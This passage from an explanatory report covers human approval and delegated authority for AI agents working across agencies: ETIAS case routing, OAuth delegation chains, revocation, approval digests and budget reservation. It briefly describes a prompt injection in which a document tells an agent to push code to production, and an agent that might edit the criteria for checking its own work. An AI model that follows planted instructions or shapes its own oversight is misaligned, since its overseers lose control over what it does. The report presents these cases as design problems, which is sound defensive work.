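An outdated rota can lead to unauthorised approvals as well as delays. If the software sends a request to someone who is asleep or has left, the lack of a reply shows that something is wrong. If the request reaches someone who has moved to another post but still has a login, that person may approve it in good faith, and the decision record will show a plausible name even though that person had no authority to approve. The system should therefore check at the moment of approval that the person still holds the post. It is also better for each agency to keep its own rota and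 let the shared system consult it when needed, since any copy begins to go out of date at once. A group mailbox avoids the problem of absence but leaves it unclear which of its readers made the decision.

A substitute must hold the same power as the person she replaces. In the *Adams* case, the Minister of State seemed an obvious substitute for the Secretary of State, but his signature could not make the detention lawful. The same event should also be unlikely to make both officials unreachable, so two people who live in the riverside district are a poor choice. The register should specify when the substitute takes over and whether the first official can still answer. Otherwise, a deputy could approve an evacuation and the commander could refuse it a minute later.

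### Four design questions

Cheng and Cheng propose moving much of this work into one shared component, so that an organisation's agents would no longer each contain their own approval rules. An agent that reached a decision point would send a request to the component, which would find a person if one was needed, collect the answer and return it. The designers have to answer four questions about each request.

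The component first checks the request against preset conditions for involving a person, such as whether the case is unlike those the model covers. If none applies, it involves nobody. Otherwise, it finds the right person through role resolution. The workflow specifies only a role, such as a manager in a particular reporting line or a designated regulatory officer, and the component looks up who holds that role while the process is running. Staff can then change posts without anyone rewriting the workflow.

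The remaining questions are what kind of input the person gives and where they receive the request. Cheng and Cheng would send urgent approval requests by text message or workplace chat, and less urgent ones by email or to a dashboard. In the flood, the evacuation order might go to the commander's phone as a request to approve or reject, while the bus agency's finance office would see the cost on a dashboard the next morning.

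These questions cover the later columns of the register better than the earlier ones. None of them covers which legal power the person would be using, and the examples come from businesses. Between agencies, a component could correctly look up "person who approves road closures" but in the wrong organisation's chart. The questions also barely cover substitutes. In one of the two modes that Cheng and Cheng describe, the agent keeps asking the component for a decision until the request is complete, which could take a long time if the only approver is ill.

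Another difficulty is that the agent's request contains the criteria for whether a person or the system should approve the action, and it may contain the facts as well. The joint cybersecurity guidance of May 2026 would have designers or operators choose which actions need approval. This arrangement is compatible with the guidance if officials write the criteria and the agent only passes them on, but an agent that could edit the criteria would be helping to decide whether anyone checked its work. The component's reply states whether a person or an automated process made the decision, so an auditor could at least count how often no person was involved.

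Cheng and Cheng propose a design but report no trial, so there is no evidence yet on how often such a component would find the right person.

### How ETIAS assigns a case

EU legislators have specified in much more detail who makes which decisions in the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). The system will screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel to any of 30 European countries.

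Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), software compares each application for a travel authorisation with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation without an official seeing the application. If it finds a match, called a hit, staff at a Central Unit have 12 hours to check whether the record concerns the applicant. If the only hit belongs to someone else with the same name, they delete it and the software issues the authorisation. If the record fits, or if doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the case goes to the ETIAS National Unit of one country. It also goes there if the applicant answers yes to a background question, for instance about past convictions, and there is no other hit.

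The Central Unit decides whether a record is about the traveller, and the national unit decides whether the traveller may travel. Software can approve a traveller by itself, but only a national unit can refuse one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021) later changed the division of work by requiring every watchlist hit to go to a national unit. It also requires the system to record which member of the Central Unit's staff carried out each check, with the outcome and the justification. The original rules already required this kind of record for the national unit's risk assessment, so the person who carried out each human step is now recorded.

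#### Choosing the responsible country

Several countries may have supplied the records that produced the hits, and the applicant may be planning to visit yet another. Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* has the software choose between them as follows:

1. If only one country supplied the data behind the hits, that country is responsible.
2. If several did, the software looks for alerts that the applicant is wanted for arrest, then for alerts refusing entry, then for reports that the travel document is lost, stolen or invalid. It stops at the first kind it finds and chooses the country with the most recent data of that kind.
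3. If the countries' data include none of these, the country with the most recent data of any kind is responsible.
4. If no country's data triggered the manual processing, responsibility falls to the country where the applicant first intends to stay.

If the software still can't identify a country, the ETIAS Central Unit does so. The care home resident had no fallback office like this.

Suppose a traveller wants to visit Portugal. Two years ago Germany issued an alert refusing her entry, and last month Italy reported her passport stolen. Germany is responsible for the decision, because an alert refusing entry ranks above a stolen-passport report, even though Italy's data are newer. Portugal has no role in it.

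Germany's national unit has little to decide either, because both of these hits require it to refuse. The officials who entered the alerts and the Central Unit staff who matched them to her made the human judgements in her case. For most other hits, the national unit has to assess the risk itself. Where a hit comes from the risk indicators, which describe types of traveller and not individuals, the regulation forbids an automatic decision and requires an individual assessment. A register that listed "national unit decides" for every hit would mislead readers about where people exercise discretion, even though it named the right office.

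#### Consultation and deadlines

When other countries supplied data behind the hits, the Central Unit notifies them and they have 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion. If a country doesn't reply, its silence counts as a positive opinion. If any of them gives a negative opinion, the responsible country must refuse. An English minister who let a colleague's objection decide an appeal would repeat the mistake in *Lavender*, but here the legislators expressly gave the consulted countries this power.

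If Europol, the EU's police agency, supplied the data, it also has 60 hours to give an opinion, and silence again counts as a positive one. Its objection is weaker, however, because the national unit may still issue the authorisation if it justifies the decision and records its reasons.

The whole process must normally end within 96 hours of an admissible application. If the Central Unit uses its full 12 hours and a consulted country its full 60, the national unit has at most 24 hours left. A request for more documents extends the limit. The applicant gets 10 days to supply them, and the national unit then has another 96 hours, or 48 hours from an interview if it holds one.

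A refused applicant can appeal in the country that refused her. If Germany refused her only because Italy objected, she would have to go to a German court, where Germany would be defending an Italian opinion it might not share. The 2021 amendments let only the two national units concerned see the opinion during processing. On appeal, she gets access to the information in her file, subject to data protection rules.

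Nobody has yet tested these rules on real applications, because ETIAS has not started. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another postponement in August. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) attributes the uncertainty partly to difficulties with the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border register. Rowland (2026) wrote in *ETIAS* on 17 October that a launch before the end of the year was unlikely. The Serbian news site Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has announced a start in 2027, but the Commission has not set a date.

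#### Linked identities

Regulation (EU) 2019/817, a related EU law, uses a different rule to assign decisions about linked identity records. The regulation connects border and migration databases, and software links records that may describe the same person under different identities. A person must then determine whether the link reflects a common name, a clerical error or fraud.

Article 29 generally assigns that check to the authority whose new or updated record produced the link. If a border officer registers a traveller's entry and the software finds a similar person in the visa database, the border authority checks the link. If the link appears while a consulate handles a visa application, the visa authority checks it. Links that arise from an ETIAS application go to the ETIAS units. The software records the responsible authority in the file on the link.

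An exception applies to links to certain police alerts, including those on people wanted for arrest, missing people and people under discreet surveillance. The country that created the alert checks these links through its national bureau for such alerts. That country knows why it is looking for the person, and it would probably not want a passport officer to reveal discreet surveillance by asking about it.

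The general rule assigns the decision to whoever is dealing with the person now and can ask for another document, while ETIAS assigns it to the country that supplied the adverse record and knows its background. Both choices are reasonable for the questions they address, which is a good reason not to use one routing rule for every decision in a shared system.

### When several authorities must agree

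Some actions need approval from more than one named authority. Designers can ask the authorities in sequence, require all of them to approve jointly, require approval from a set number of them, or let the action proceed unless one of them vetoes it. These arrangements differ mainly when an authority disagrees or is slow to answer.

| Arrangement | If one party objects | If one party does not answer |
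|---|---|---|
| In sequence | The process stops there, and later parties may never see it | The process waits |
| Jointly | No action | No action |
| Two out of three | The other two can proceed | The other two can proceed |
| Veto over the whole action, as for countries consulted in ETIAS | The action does not go ahead | The action can go ahead |
| Veto over one's own part, as with a red card | That party stays out, and others may proceed | That party's part can go ahead |

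A sequence suits authorities that answer different questions, like the Central Unit and the national units. It can work less well when they answer the same question, because the later official may assume that the earlier one checked properly. The order also matters, because if the transport manager considers the buses before the commander considers the evacuation, a shortage of drivers could stop the proposal before the person responsible for the residents' safety has seen it.

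Joint approval gives all the approvers the same version at the same time, and any of them can block it. The EU AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches works this way. A deadlock leaves things as they are, which is sensible when the proposal is to detain a traveller whom the software may have misidentified, but much less so when a river is rising beside a district where people are asleep. Under Unified Command, a dispute over the buses need not hold up the road closure, but it would if software bundled every action into one joint approval.

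Requiring approval from a set number of officials in a group, rather than all of them, protects against absence but weakens protection against mistakes. Suppose each of three officials is reachable nine times out of ten, independently of the others. All three are reachable about 73% of the time (0.9³), and at least two are reachable about 97% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³). Now suppose each would wrongly approve a bad proposal one time in ten, also independently. All three would approve it once in a thousand cases, and at least two would approve it 28 times in a thousand. Both calculations are optimistic for a flood, because one power cut can make all three officials unreachable and one wrong map can mislead them all.

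Voting also requires that the voters hold the same power. Two of three deputies could approve an evacuation if the county executive had delegated the decision to them on those terms. But the fire service and the transport agency could not outvote the police on closing the river road, because that power belongs to the police.

Under both joint approval and a veto, a single objection stops the action. The main difference is what happens when an official doesn't reply. Joint approval then blocks the action, while a veto lets it go ahead. ETIAS gives consulted countries a veto, so a national unit that falls behind on its replies loses its chance to object in those cases without choosing to.

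Military coalitions use a narrower veto. In coalition air operations, one commander directs the planning, but each country keeps control over its own forces. A senior officer from each country, known as the red card holder, can refuse a mission assigned to that country's aircraft, for instance because the strike would violate the country's rules of engagement or the law as the country interprets it. Australia and Britain kept this power during the 2003 air operations over Iraq.

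When a country uses its red card, its aircraft stay out of the strike, but the target can remain on the list and the commander may assign it to another country's aircraft. The refusal protects the objecting government's authority over its own forces but does not by itself protect the people near the target. In ETIAS, by contrast, one country's objection blocks the ordinary authorisation for the whole area. The main exception is that a country may in some circumstances still issue an authorisation valid only for its own territory.

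Planning software could reassign a refused mission in seconds. It might well treat a red card the same way as a broken engine and look for another aircraft. If the officer refused because of a school beside the target, the next country's officer needs to know about the school before accepting. The coalition could require a person to approve any reassignment that follows a refusal on legal grounds, and could pass on the reason with the mission. Governments may resist sharing the reason, because their rules of engagement are often secret and a detailed reason would reveal them.

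## Delegating authority to software across organisations

Suppose a transport agency's system receives a request for twelve buses from an account called "county-emergency", with the correct password. The agency cannot tell whether the county's duty officer asked for twelve buses or a software agent chose that number. It also has no way of knowing that the officer had limited the agent to ten.

AI agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority, according to *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, a Biometric Update article on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

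*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a doctor's abilities and opens all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a stock caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the recording.

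### Tokens and credentials

OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for letting one online service use another on a person's behalf without her password. A traveller may want her online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline. She logs in to the airline and agrees, and the airline's authorisation server issues the calendar a token, a piece of data that represents her consent, including what the calendar may do and for how long. The calendar presents the token with each request, and the airline checks it before releasing the itinerary. This works even when the traveller is offline. A county's software may similarly have to act while the county executive is asleep.

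Issuers usually sign tokens digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the token was signed with that secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

OpenID Connect extends OAuth to cover identity. An identity provider, such as Google or an organisation's own login service, checks who a person is and issues an ID token that other services can verify.

Verifiable credentials do a similar job without relying on one central provider. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles: an issuer signs claims about someone or something, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it. The county could issue its agent a credential that the transport agency checks against the county's public key. The agent can reveal only the claims that a request needs.

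An identity provider can track which services an agent contacts, and a police force might not want another body to know this about its investigations. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues therefore expect many systems to combine the two, for example by placing a credential inside a token.

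### What the official signs and what the receiver checks

South and colleagues propose extending these standards to agents. In the flood, their scheme would work as follows:

1. The county's duty officer logs in to an identity provider that both agencies trust and receives an ID token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent has its own ID token, with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of what it can and cannot do.
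3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a receiver can check whether she has revoked it.
4. The agent presents all three tokens when it requests buses.
5. The transport agency's system checks the signature, confirms that both ID tokens are valid and compares the request with the limits in the delegation token.

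The system can now refuse the request for twelve buses, because the duty officer authorised no more than ten. Even a request for ten doesn't oblige the agency to send any. The county's duty officer has no authority over the fleet, so the officer can only authorise the county's agent to ask for buses.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. For example, an agent that may read the list of residents who need help to evacuate may still have no right to send it to a charity.

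The duty officer would probably prefer to write her limits in ordinary language, such as "buses for the riverside district, but leave the school service alone". South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce by itself, partly because an attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads. They propose that a language model translate the sentence into a structured list of resources, here perhaps depots and vehicle numbers. The duty officer would review the list, and conventional software would enforce it. They acknowledge that a reviewer can miss translation errors, especially in a long policy, and they leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work.

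When the agent passes work to another organisation's agent, the receiving agent can reply with its own structured interpretation of the limits. Either the duty officer or the first agent then approves that interpretation. If the first agent approves it, no one will have asked the duty officer whether it matches what she meant.

### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that tokens alone suit agents poorly. A token's contents stay the same after issue, while circumstances change and agents choose actions that nobody listed in advance. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, would instead keep delegations in a live record and check it whenever an agent tries to do something. They distinguish six types, which designers can mostly combine:

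| Type | Restriction | Example in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The agent can do anything the duty officer can |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | It may request buses but not send alerts |
| Conditional | A stated condition must hold | It may request buses only while the river is above a set level |
| Limited in depth | The number of times recipients may pass the authority on | It may use a charity's agent, which may not bring in another |
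| Limited in time | A start or end time | Its authority ends at 18:00 |
| Approved by a group | Several people must authorise the grant | Two of three named deputies must sign |

Full delegation amounts to impersonation, and it is hard to see a good use for it between agencies. For example, an agent that only has to find buses would also get the duty officer's permission to alert the whole county.

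In this framework, an agent may use a resource only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may use it. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. Ibrahim and Li illustrate the benefit with an agent that reads design documents for a software team. One document contains a malicious instruction to push the team's code to production. The agent may try to follow the instruction, but it has permission only to read, so the attempt fails. The protection is weaker if the reading agent passes bad advice to another agent that has permission to change the code.

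They also measured how much the extra checks slow a system down. They generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations, and ran 1,000 operations in each scenario. The median check took under 7 milliseconds even in the largest scenario, and delegation lengthened the median by at most about a third. The mean roughly doubled in the larger scenarios, which indicates that a minority of checks became much slower. Recording a new delegation took a median of 4 to 10 milliseconds.

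These delays are negligible compared with the time an official takes to read a request. But all the tests ran on one computer, with chains that extended at most two steps beyond the first agent, so they don't show how long a check would take if the transport agency had to contact the county's server during a power cut.

### Authority can only shrink along a chain

An agent can't pass on more authority than it received. Suppose a chain contains *n* grants, and grant *i* permits a set of actions *Aᵢ*, spending up to *mᵢ*, until time *tᵢ*. The last agent in the chain then has:

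- permitted actions: *A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ*, meaning only those that every grant permits
- money: the smallest of *m₁, m₂, …, mₙ*
- expiry: the earliest of *t₁, t₂, …, tₙ*

Any conditions add up, so all of them must hold at once.

Suppose the county authorises its agent to spend up to $50,000 until 18:00 on housing and feeding evacuated residents. The agent authorises a charity's agent to spend $20,000 of this, but sets the expiry at 20:00 and allows spending on coach hire.

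| Grant | Actions | Money | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| County to its own agent | Hotel rooms, meals | $50,000 | 18:00 |
| County's agent to the charity's agent | Hotel rooms, coaches | $20,000 | 20:00 |
| Effective grant | Hotel rooms | $20,000 | 18:00 |

The charity's agent can't hire coaches, because the county never granted that authority, and it can't buy meals, because the county's agent didn't pass that authority on. The extra two hours also have no effect.

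A system could refuse to issue a grant that exceeds its parent grant, or issue it and apply the parent's limits later. Refusing seems better, because otherwise the charity may plan around a 20:00 limit and not discover the real one until a hotel turns away a family at 18:30. Some of the tokens that Zhou and Zhang describe enforce the parent's limits cryptographically, so an agent can narrow a grant before passing it on but cannot widen it.

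The rule applies to each chain separately, so several chains together can exceed the budget. If the county's agent grants $20,000 each to three charities, every chain stays within its limits, but the charities together could spend $60,000 when the budget is $50,000. The county needs a running total that all the charities' agents check before they pay. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and past actions in this way. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits requests one at a time. Otherwise, two charities using separate payment systems could both see the last $10,000 and both spend it.

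Actions are also harder to compare than amounts or times. The county might authorise "emergency accommodation" and the charity might book a campsite. Unless both use the same definitions, their systems can calculate different intersections from the same two grants. Ibrahim and Li leave each field to define which permissions are narrower than others, so agencies would have to agree on this before an emergency.

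An agent may also hold grants from several organisations. If the state government separately pays the charity for meals, the charity's agent may buy meals under the state's grant, but it must not use that permission to spend the county's money. In a related problem, which security engineers call the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Agents are particularly exposed to this because they take instructions in ordinary language from many sources. A receiver can reduce the risk by requiring each request to identify the grant it relies on.

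### Recording the chain in a token

To apply the shrinking rule, a hotel's booking system would need the limits of each grant in the chain. Current tokens can identify the participants but do not reliably contain those limits.

RFC 8693, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how to exchange one OAuth token for another. A token can include an "act" (actor) field that identifies whoever is currently using it. That field can contain details of a previous actor, which can in turn contain those of an earlier one. In the example, the token would identify the county's duty officer as the person represented and the charity's agent as the current actor, with the county's agent nested inside as the previous actor.

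*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, an IETF draft by Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), identifies two weaknesses in the field. It contains each actor's identity but not the limits applied at each step, so the hotel would learn who took part but not that the county's grant ended at 18:00. The authorisation server also writes the field without a signature from the county's agent confirming that it delegated to the charity's agent, so a faulty or compromised server could list a delegation that never took place. The draft proposes an additional field that records every delegation in order.

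Other proposals address the same gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OAuth has no common rules for preserving, disclosing and validating a path of delegations across several exchanges. It defines six ways to do so, some of which reveal the full path and others only part. Police might need a partial version to hide that a request for hotel rooms began with a witness protection unit. The hotel would then have to trust someone else's check of the hidden steps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers agents that act for people across organisations, where systems currently represent the same actors inconsistently.

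All of these are Internet-Drafts, which may change or be replaced at any time. The IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), an earlier draft on the subject, carries the usual notice that drafts last six months at most and should be cited only as "work in progress". Agencies that connect their systems now will probably have to agree on their own format and replace it later.

### Withdrawing a grant

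The systems should distinguish between the duty officer withdrawing her consent, perhaps because the river has stopped rising, and leaving her job. If she withdraws consent, the agent should lose that authority at once. If she leaves, the grant may have come from her office and remain legally valid. Tying the grant to her personal account will cut off the agent when the county closes the account, possibly during an evacuation, while tying it to the office may leave her successor in charge of an agent he does not know about. The Canadian guide's rule, under which a department normally pauses, reassigns or deactivates an agent when its owner leaves, is a reasonable compromise as long as somebody is on duty to reassign it.

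When the county revokes its agent's grant, the charity's agent loses the authority it received through that grant but keeps any it received by another route. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that works this way, preserving access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain remains valid. The charity's agent could therefore keep buying meals with the state's money after losing the county's.

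Organisations can learn of a withdrawal at different times even if all their systems work as designed. Suppose the duty officer revokes the grant at 17:05. The transport agency checks the county's revocation service at every request, so it refuses the next one. The charity checks every 15 minutes, most recently at 17:00, so its agent can keep booking rooms until 17:15. A hotel that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept the grant until 18:00.

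The county can shorten these gaps by issuing tokens that last ten minutes and renewing them for as long as the grant stands. A receiver that never checks for revocation would then honour a withdrawn grant for ten minutes at most. But if floodwater shuts down the county's servers, all its agents will lose their authority within ten minutes. Requiring a check at every request creates a similar problem, because a receiver that can't reach the county must either refuse a request that may be valid or accept one whose grant may have been withdrawn. Agencies should decide in advance which to do for each kind of action. They might accept unchecked requests for buses, which a manager can recall, but refuse them for payments.

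Ibrahim and Li prove that once no valid delegation supports an agent's access, their system will deny the agent's next request. They assume a centralised trust domain that all the agents can reach. One company can set this up fairly easily, but separate agencies would have to either rely on a record that one of them controls or keep copies that may fall out of date.

Work already under way is harder to stop. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent may continue after the agent that instructed it has changed its plan, and that stored data can remain after the right to read the original has ended. An agent that never received confirmation of a booking may also retry it after the grant has ended. The receiver should therefore check the grant just before acting, even if it already checked when the request joined the queue. Revoking a grant doesn't bring back a bus that has left the depot, so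 someone with authority over the bus still has to decide whether to recall it.

### Standards for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its work on agent identity with fairly basic questions. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update.

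*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should become involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should remain separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

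NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory, but the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

Organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work only with a specified recipient, as Fisher (2026) explains in *Back to the Future*, the first post in NIST's series. He also warns that adopting modern protocols does not automatically fix overly broad access. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. This protection matters because someone who steals an agent's token may be able to use the agent's authority.

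The project may be of limited help to agencies that work together. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the demonstration proposed in February as one for enterprise settings, and the October principles add consumer uses. An enterprise normally has one security department that can issue an agent's identity and withdraw it everywhere. The police, the transport agency and the county each have their own security department, and none of the three can close an account at another agency.

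### What a valid credential leaves open

If every check succeeds, the transport agency knows that someone with the duty officer's key gave this agent certain permissions, and it has not heard that anyone has withdrawn them. But it does not know whether the duty officer had the legal power to grant them. In the *Adams* case, a token signed by the Minister of State could have passed every technical check, and the detention would still have been unlawful because the power belonged to the Secretary of State.

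Ibrahim and Li's mathematical proof has the same limit. It guarantees that any agent's access can be traced back to a person whom the existing system permits to use the resource. If an administrator entered the wrong person in that system, the guarantee still holds even though the law does not authorise the access. Agencies could take the citation for the statute or written delegation behind each power from their register of decisions and add it to the token. Software could then reject a token without a citation, but a lawyer would have to judge whether the cited provision allowed the grant.

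South and colleagues hope that verifiable grants of authority will reduce reliance on apparent authority, the legal doctrine that someone can be bound by a representative's acts if an outsider reasonably believed the representative had permission. A hotel, for example, would benefit from being able to check a representative's permission instead of guessing. But public powers come from legislation, and officials generally cannot gain a power by appearing to hold it, even with a valid digital signature.

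The signature is also weaker evidence of what the official knew than South and colleagues suggest. They would require it partly to ensure that she knowingly granted the listed permissions, but she may have signed a long list without reading it, or an intruder may have used her key. A credential cannot show that the grant was sensible either. The charity's agent could hold a lawful, unexpired and properly signed grant of $20,000 for hotel rooms and spend it all at a hotel on the wrong side of the river.

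## Tying an approval to the action carried out

A valid credential shows that someone may act, but the system can still do something other than what an official approved. On 9 January 2025, staff at Los Angeles County's emergency operations centre addressed an evacuation warning to the neighbourhoods around the Kenneth Fire, but it went to the whole county. The county's statement that day, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), put the audience at nearly 10 million residents, plus some people in neighbouring counties.

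The fault was in ordinary alerting software. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the map of the area never reached the federal alert channel, and the software did not warn staff that the map was missing. The supplier, Genasys, believed a network disruption was the cause. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) said that Genasys could not reproduce the error, and that the software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county.

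Here the details of the action changed after staff had settled them. The facts can also change, as when the river drops, and so can the approver's authority, as when a relief commander takes over. In Kerr County, 40 minutes passed between the approval and the alert, long enough for any of these changes.

### From proposal to receipt

An approval gate can guard against all three changes if it works in six steps. For the evacuation order, they would be:

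1. Proposal: the software drafts the complete order, with its streets, deadline and wording, and freezes that version.
2. Display: it shows the incident commander that version and the forecast behind it.
3. Approval: she approves or refuses, and the system attaches her answer to that version alone.
4. Recheck: just before execution, the system confirms that the order is unchanged, that the forecast is recent enough and that she is still in command.
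5. Execution: the alerting system sends the order once.
6. Receipt: the alerting system reports what it sent and where, and the software compares this with what she approved.

The commander can judge only what the display shows her. If it shows a simplified map and the order contains a more detailed one, she may approve an order covering streets she never saw. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose that agents give the officer a chain of evidence with each estimate. Their design for Brazil's three armed forces puts a mandatory gate before any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, but it has not been prototyped.

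Someone needs to set the limits for the recheck beforehand, such as a maximum forecast age of 30 minutes. If the order fails the recheck, the software should return it to the commander with the reason rather than silently drop it, because canceling an evacuation is also the commander's decision.

A receipt that reads "message accepted" is of little use. Los Angeles County realised that its alert had gone to the wrong area only after the alert was public. Staff cancelled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. A receipt listing the area the federal channel had actually used might have exposed the error sooner, but only after the first phones had received the warning.

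### Binding the approval with a digest

A digest is a short code that a program computes from the details of an action. If any detail changes, the code changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different action with the same code. The system stores the digest with the approval, recomputes it at execution and stops if the two digests differ.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed payment protocol built around such a digest. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, whose products the protocol uses, and they report no test of it. The digest covers the payer, payee, amount, currency, fees and expiry time, among other fields. Every system has to write these details in the same way before computing the digest, since "4 a.m." and "04:00" would otherwise produce different digests for the same order.

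Suppose the commander approves the evacuation of zone R1. A new forecast arrives, and the mapping software adds zone R2 on the opposite bank. The digests below are invented.

| | Approved at 02:40 | Ready to send at 02:55 |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | R1 | R1 and R2 |
| Leave by | 05:00 | 05:00 |
| Map version | 17 | 18 |
| Digest | 8c41… | f20b… |

Without binding, the system finds an entry that reads "evacuation approved" and alerts both zones. Binding makes the system check for an approval of f20b… specifically. It finds none, so it holds the new order until the commander has considered it. If the software has kept the original version, it can still send the order for R1, which she approved, while she considers R2.

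A digest ties an approval to an evacuation order only if it covers the map that defines the area. If an order says "evacuate the riverside area" and links to a live map, its digest stays the same when someone redraws the area. The order should therefore contain the boundaries or refer to a map version that nobody can edit.

Banks already tie approvals to actions in a narrower way. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter in the UK's copy of a 2018 EU regulation, requires the authentication code for a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either invalidates the code. But the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, as the European Banking Authority notes; an account number is one option. Agencies would similarly have to decide how to identify a street, a zone or a bus.

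Designers also have to choose which details the digest includes. If it includes the minute when the software last refreshed the draft, every refresh voids the approval, and the commander has to approve the same evacuation again. If it leaves out the deadline, someone can move the deadline without asking her. This choice determines how much of the action she controls, so the agency that holds the power should make it, with advice from the supplier.

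Where the comparison takes place also matters. In Los Angeles the map was lost on its way to the federal channel, so a check inside the county's software just before upload would probably not have caught the loss. Blackburn and colleagues require the component that submits the payment to rebuild the digest from the instruction it is about to submit. The equivalent for public alerts would be a check at the federal gateway, which the county does not run. In May 2025, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, FEMA had still not fully implemented a certification programme for outside alerting software, five years after Congress required improvements.

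A digest can't detect a mistake made before the approval. If the software draws R1 around the wrong streets and the commander approves it, the codes will still match.

### Permission to act once

An approved order can still go wrong if the system executes it twice. Suppose the county's software requests ten buses and the connection drops before the transport agency replies. If the software repeats the request, twenty buses may set off. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that nothing happened.

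In ChainIT's design, the system issues a permission for one exact transaction after all the approvals and checks. The permission lasts seconds to minutes, works only for a specified recipient, and is void once the recipient uses it. Each request has its own number, so a repeated request gets the original result instead of a second payment. After a timeout, the sender must first find out what happened to the original request.

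When two people must approve an action, both must approve the same digest. A batch approval counts only if it covers each transaction in the batch. This would be a burden in a flood with 50 zones. The agencies could list all the zones in one order with a single digest, but then a change to one zone would void the approval for the other 49. They might instead write one order for each group of zones that flood together, so that a new forecast affects only some of the orders.

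### Reserving a shared limit

Some errors occur even when no action changes after approval. Suppose the county has $20,000 left in its hotel budget and two charities' agents each request $15,000 at the same moment. If both payments go through, the county overspends, but checking the digests won't reveal the problem because neither request changed.

The remedy is to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step. If *L* is the limit, *S* the amount spent and *H* the amount already held for other requests, a request for *x* succeeds only if

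*x ≤ L − S − H*

and the system adds *x* to *H* before it considers another request.

| | Balance read separately | Funds reserved |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Reads $20,000 and pays $15,000 | Holds $15,000, leaving $5,000 |
| Second request | Also reads $20,000 and pays $15,000 | Finds $5,000 and fails |
| Result | $10,000 over the limit | $5,000 still available |

Blackburn and colleagues give a similar example in which two requests for $4,000 each are made when only $5,000 remains. One succeeds, and the other gets a reply that too little capacity is left.

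The reservation keeps spending within the limit but doesn't reflect the county's priorities. Whichever request arrives first gets the money, so a charity booking rooms for tomorrow could get it ahead of one with families waiting in a hotel lobby. When a request fails for lack of funds, the software could refer both it and the earlier request to a county finance officer before paying either, though this would cause some delay.

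If a payment request needs human approval, the system should hold the money before requesting approval, or the approver may agree to a payment that is no longer possible. The hold also has to expire so that an unanswered request doesn't keep money out of use for too long, such as $15,000 held all night while the finance officer is asleep.

A reservation system for several organisations needs a single ledger that all of them can access. The county could avoid this by giving each of the two charities its own $10,000 to spend without consulting anyone, but then neither could make a $15,000 booking, even with the full $20,000 unspent. The transport agency faces the same choice with its buses, which it can keep in one pool or divide between districts.

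### Payments that no person approves

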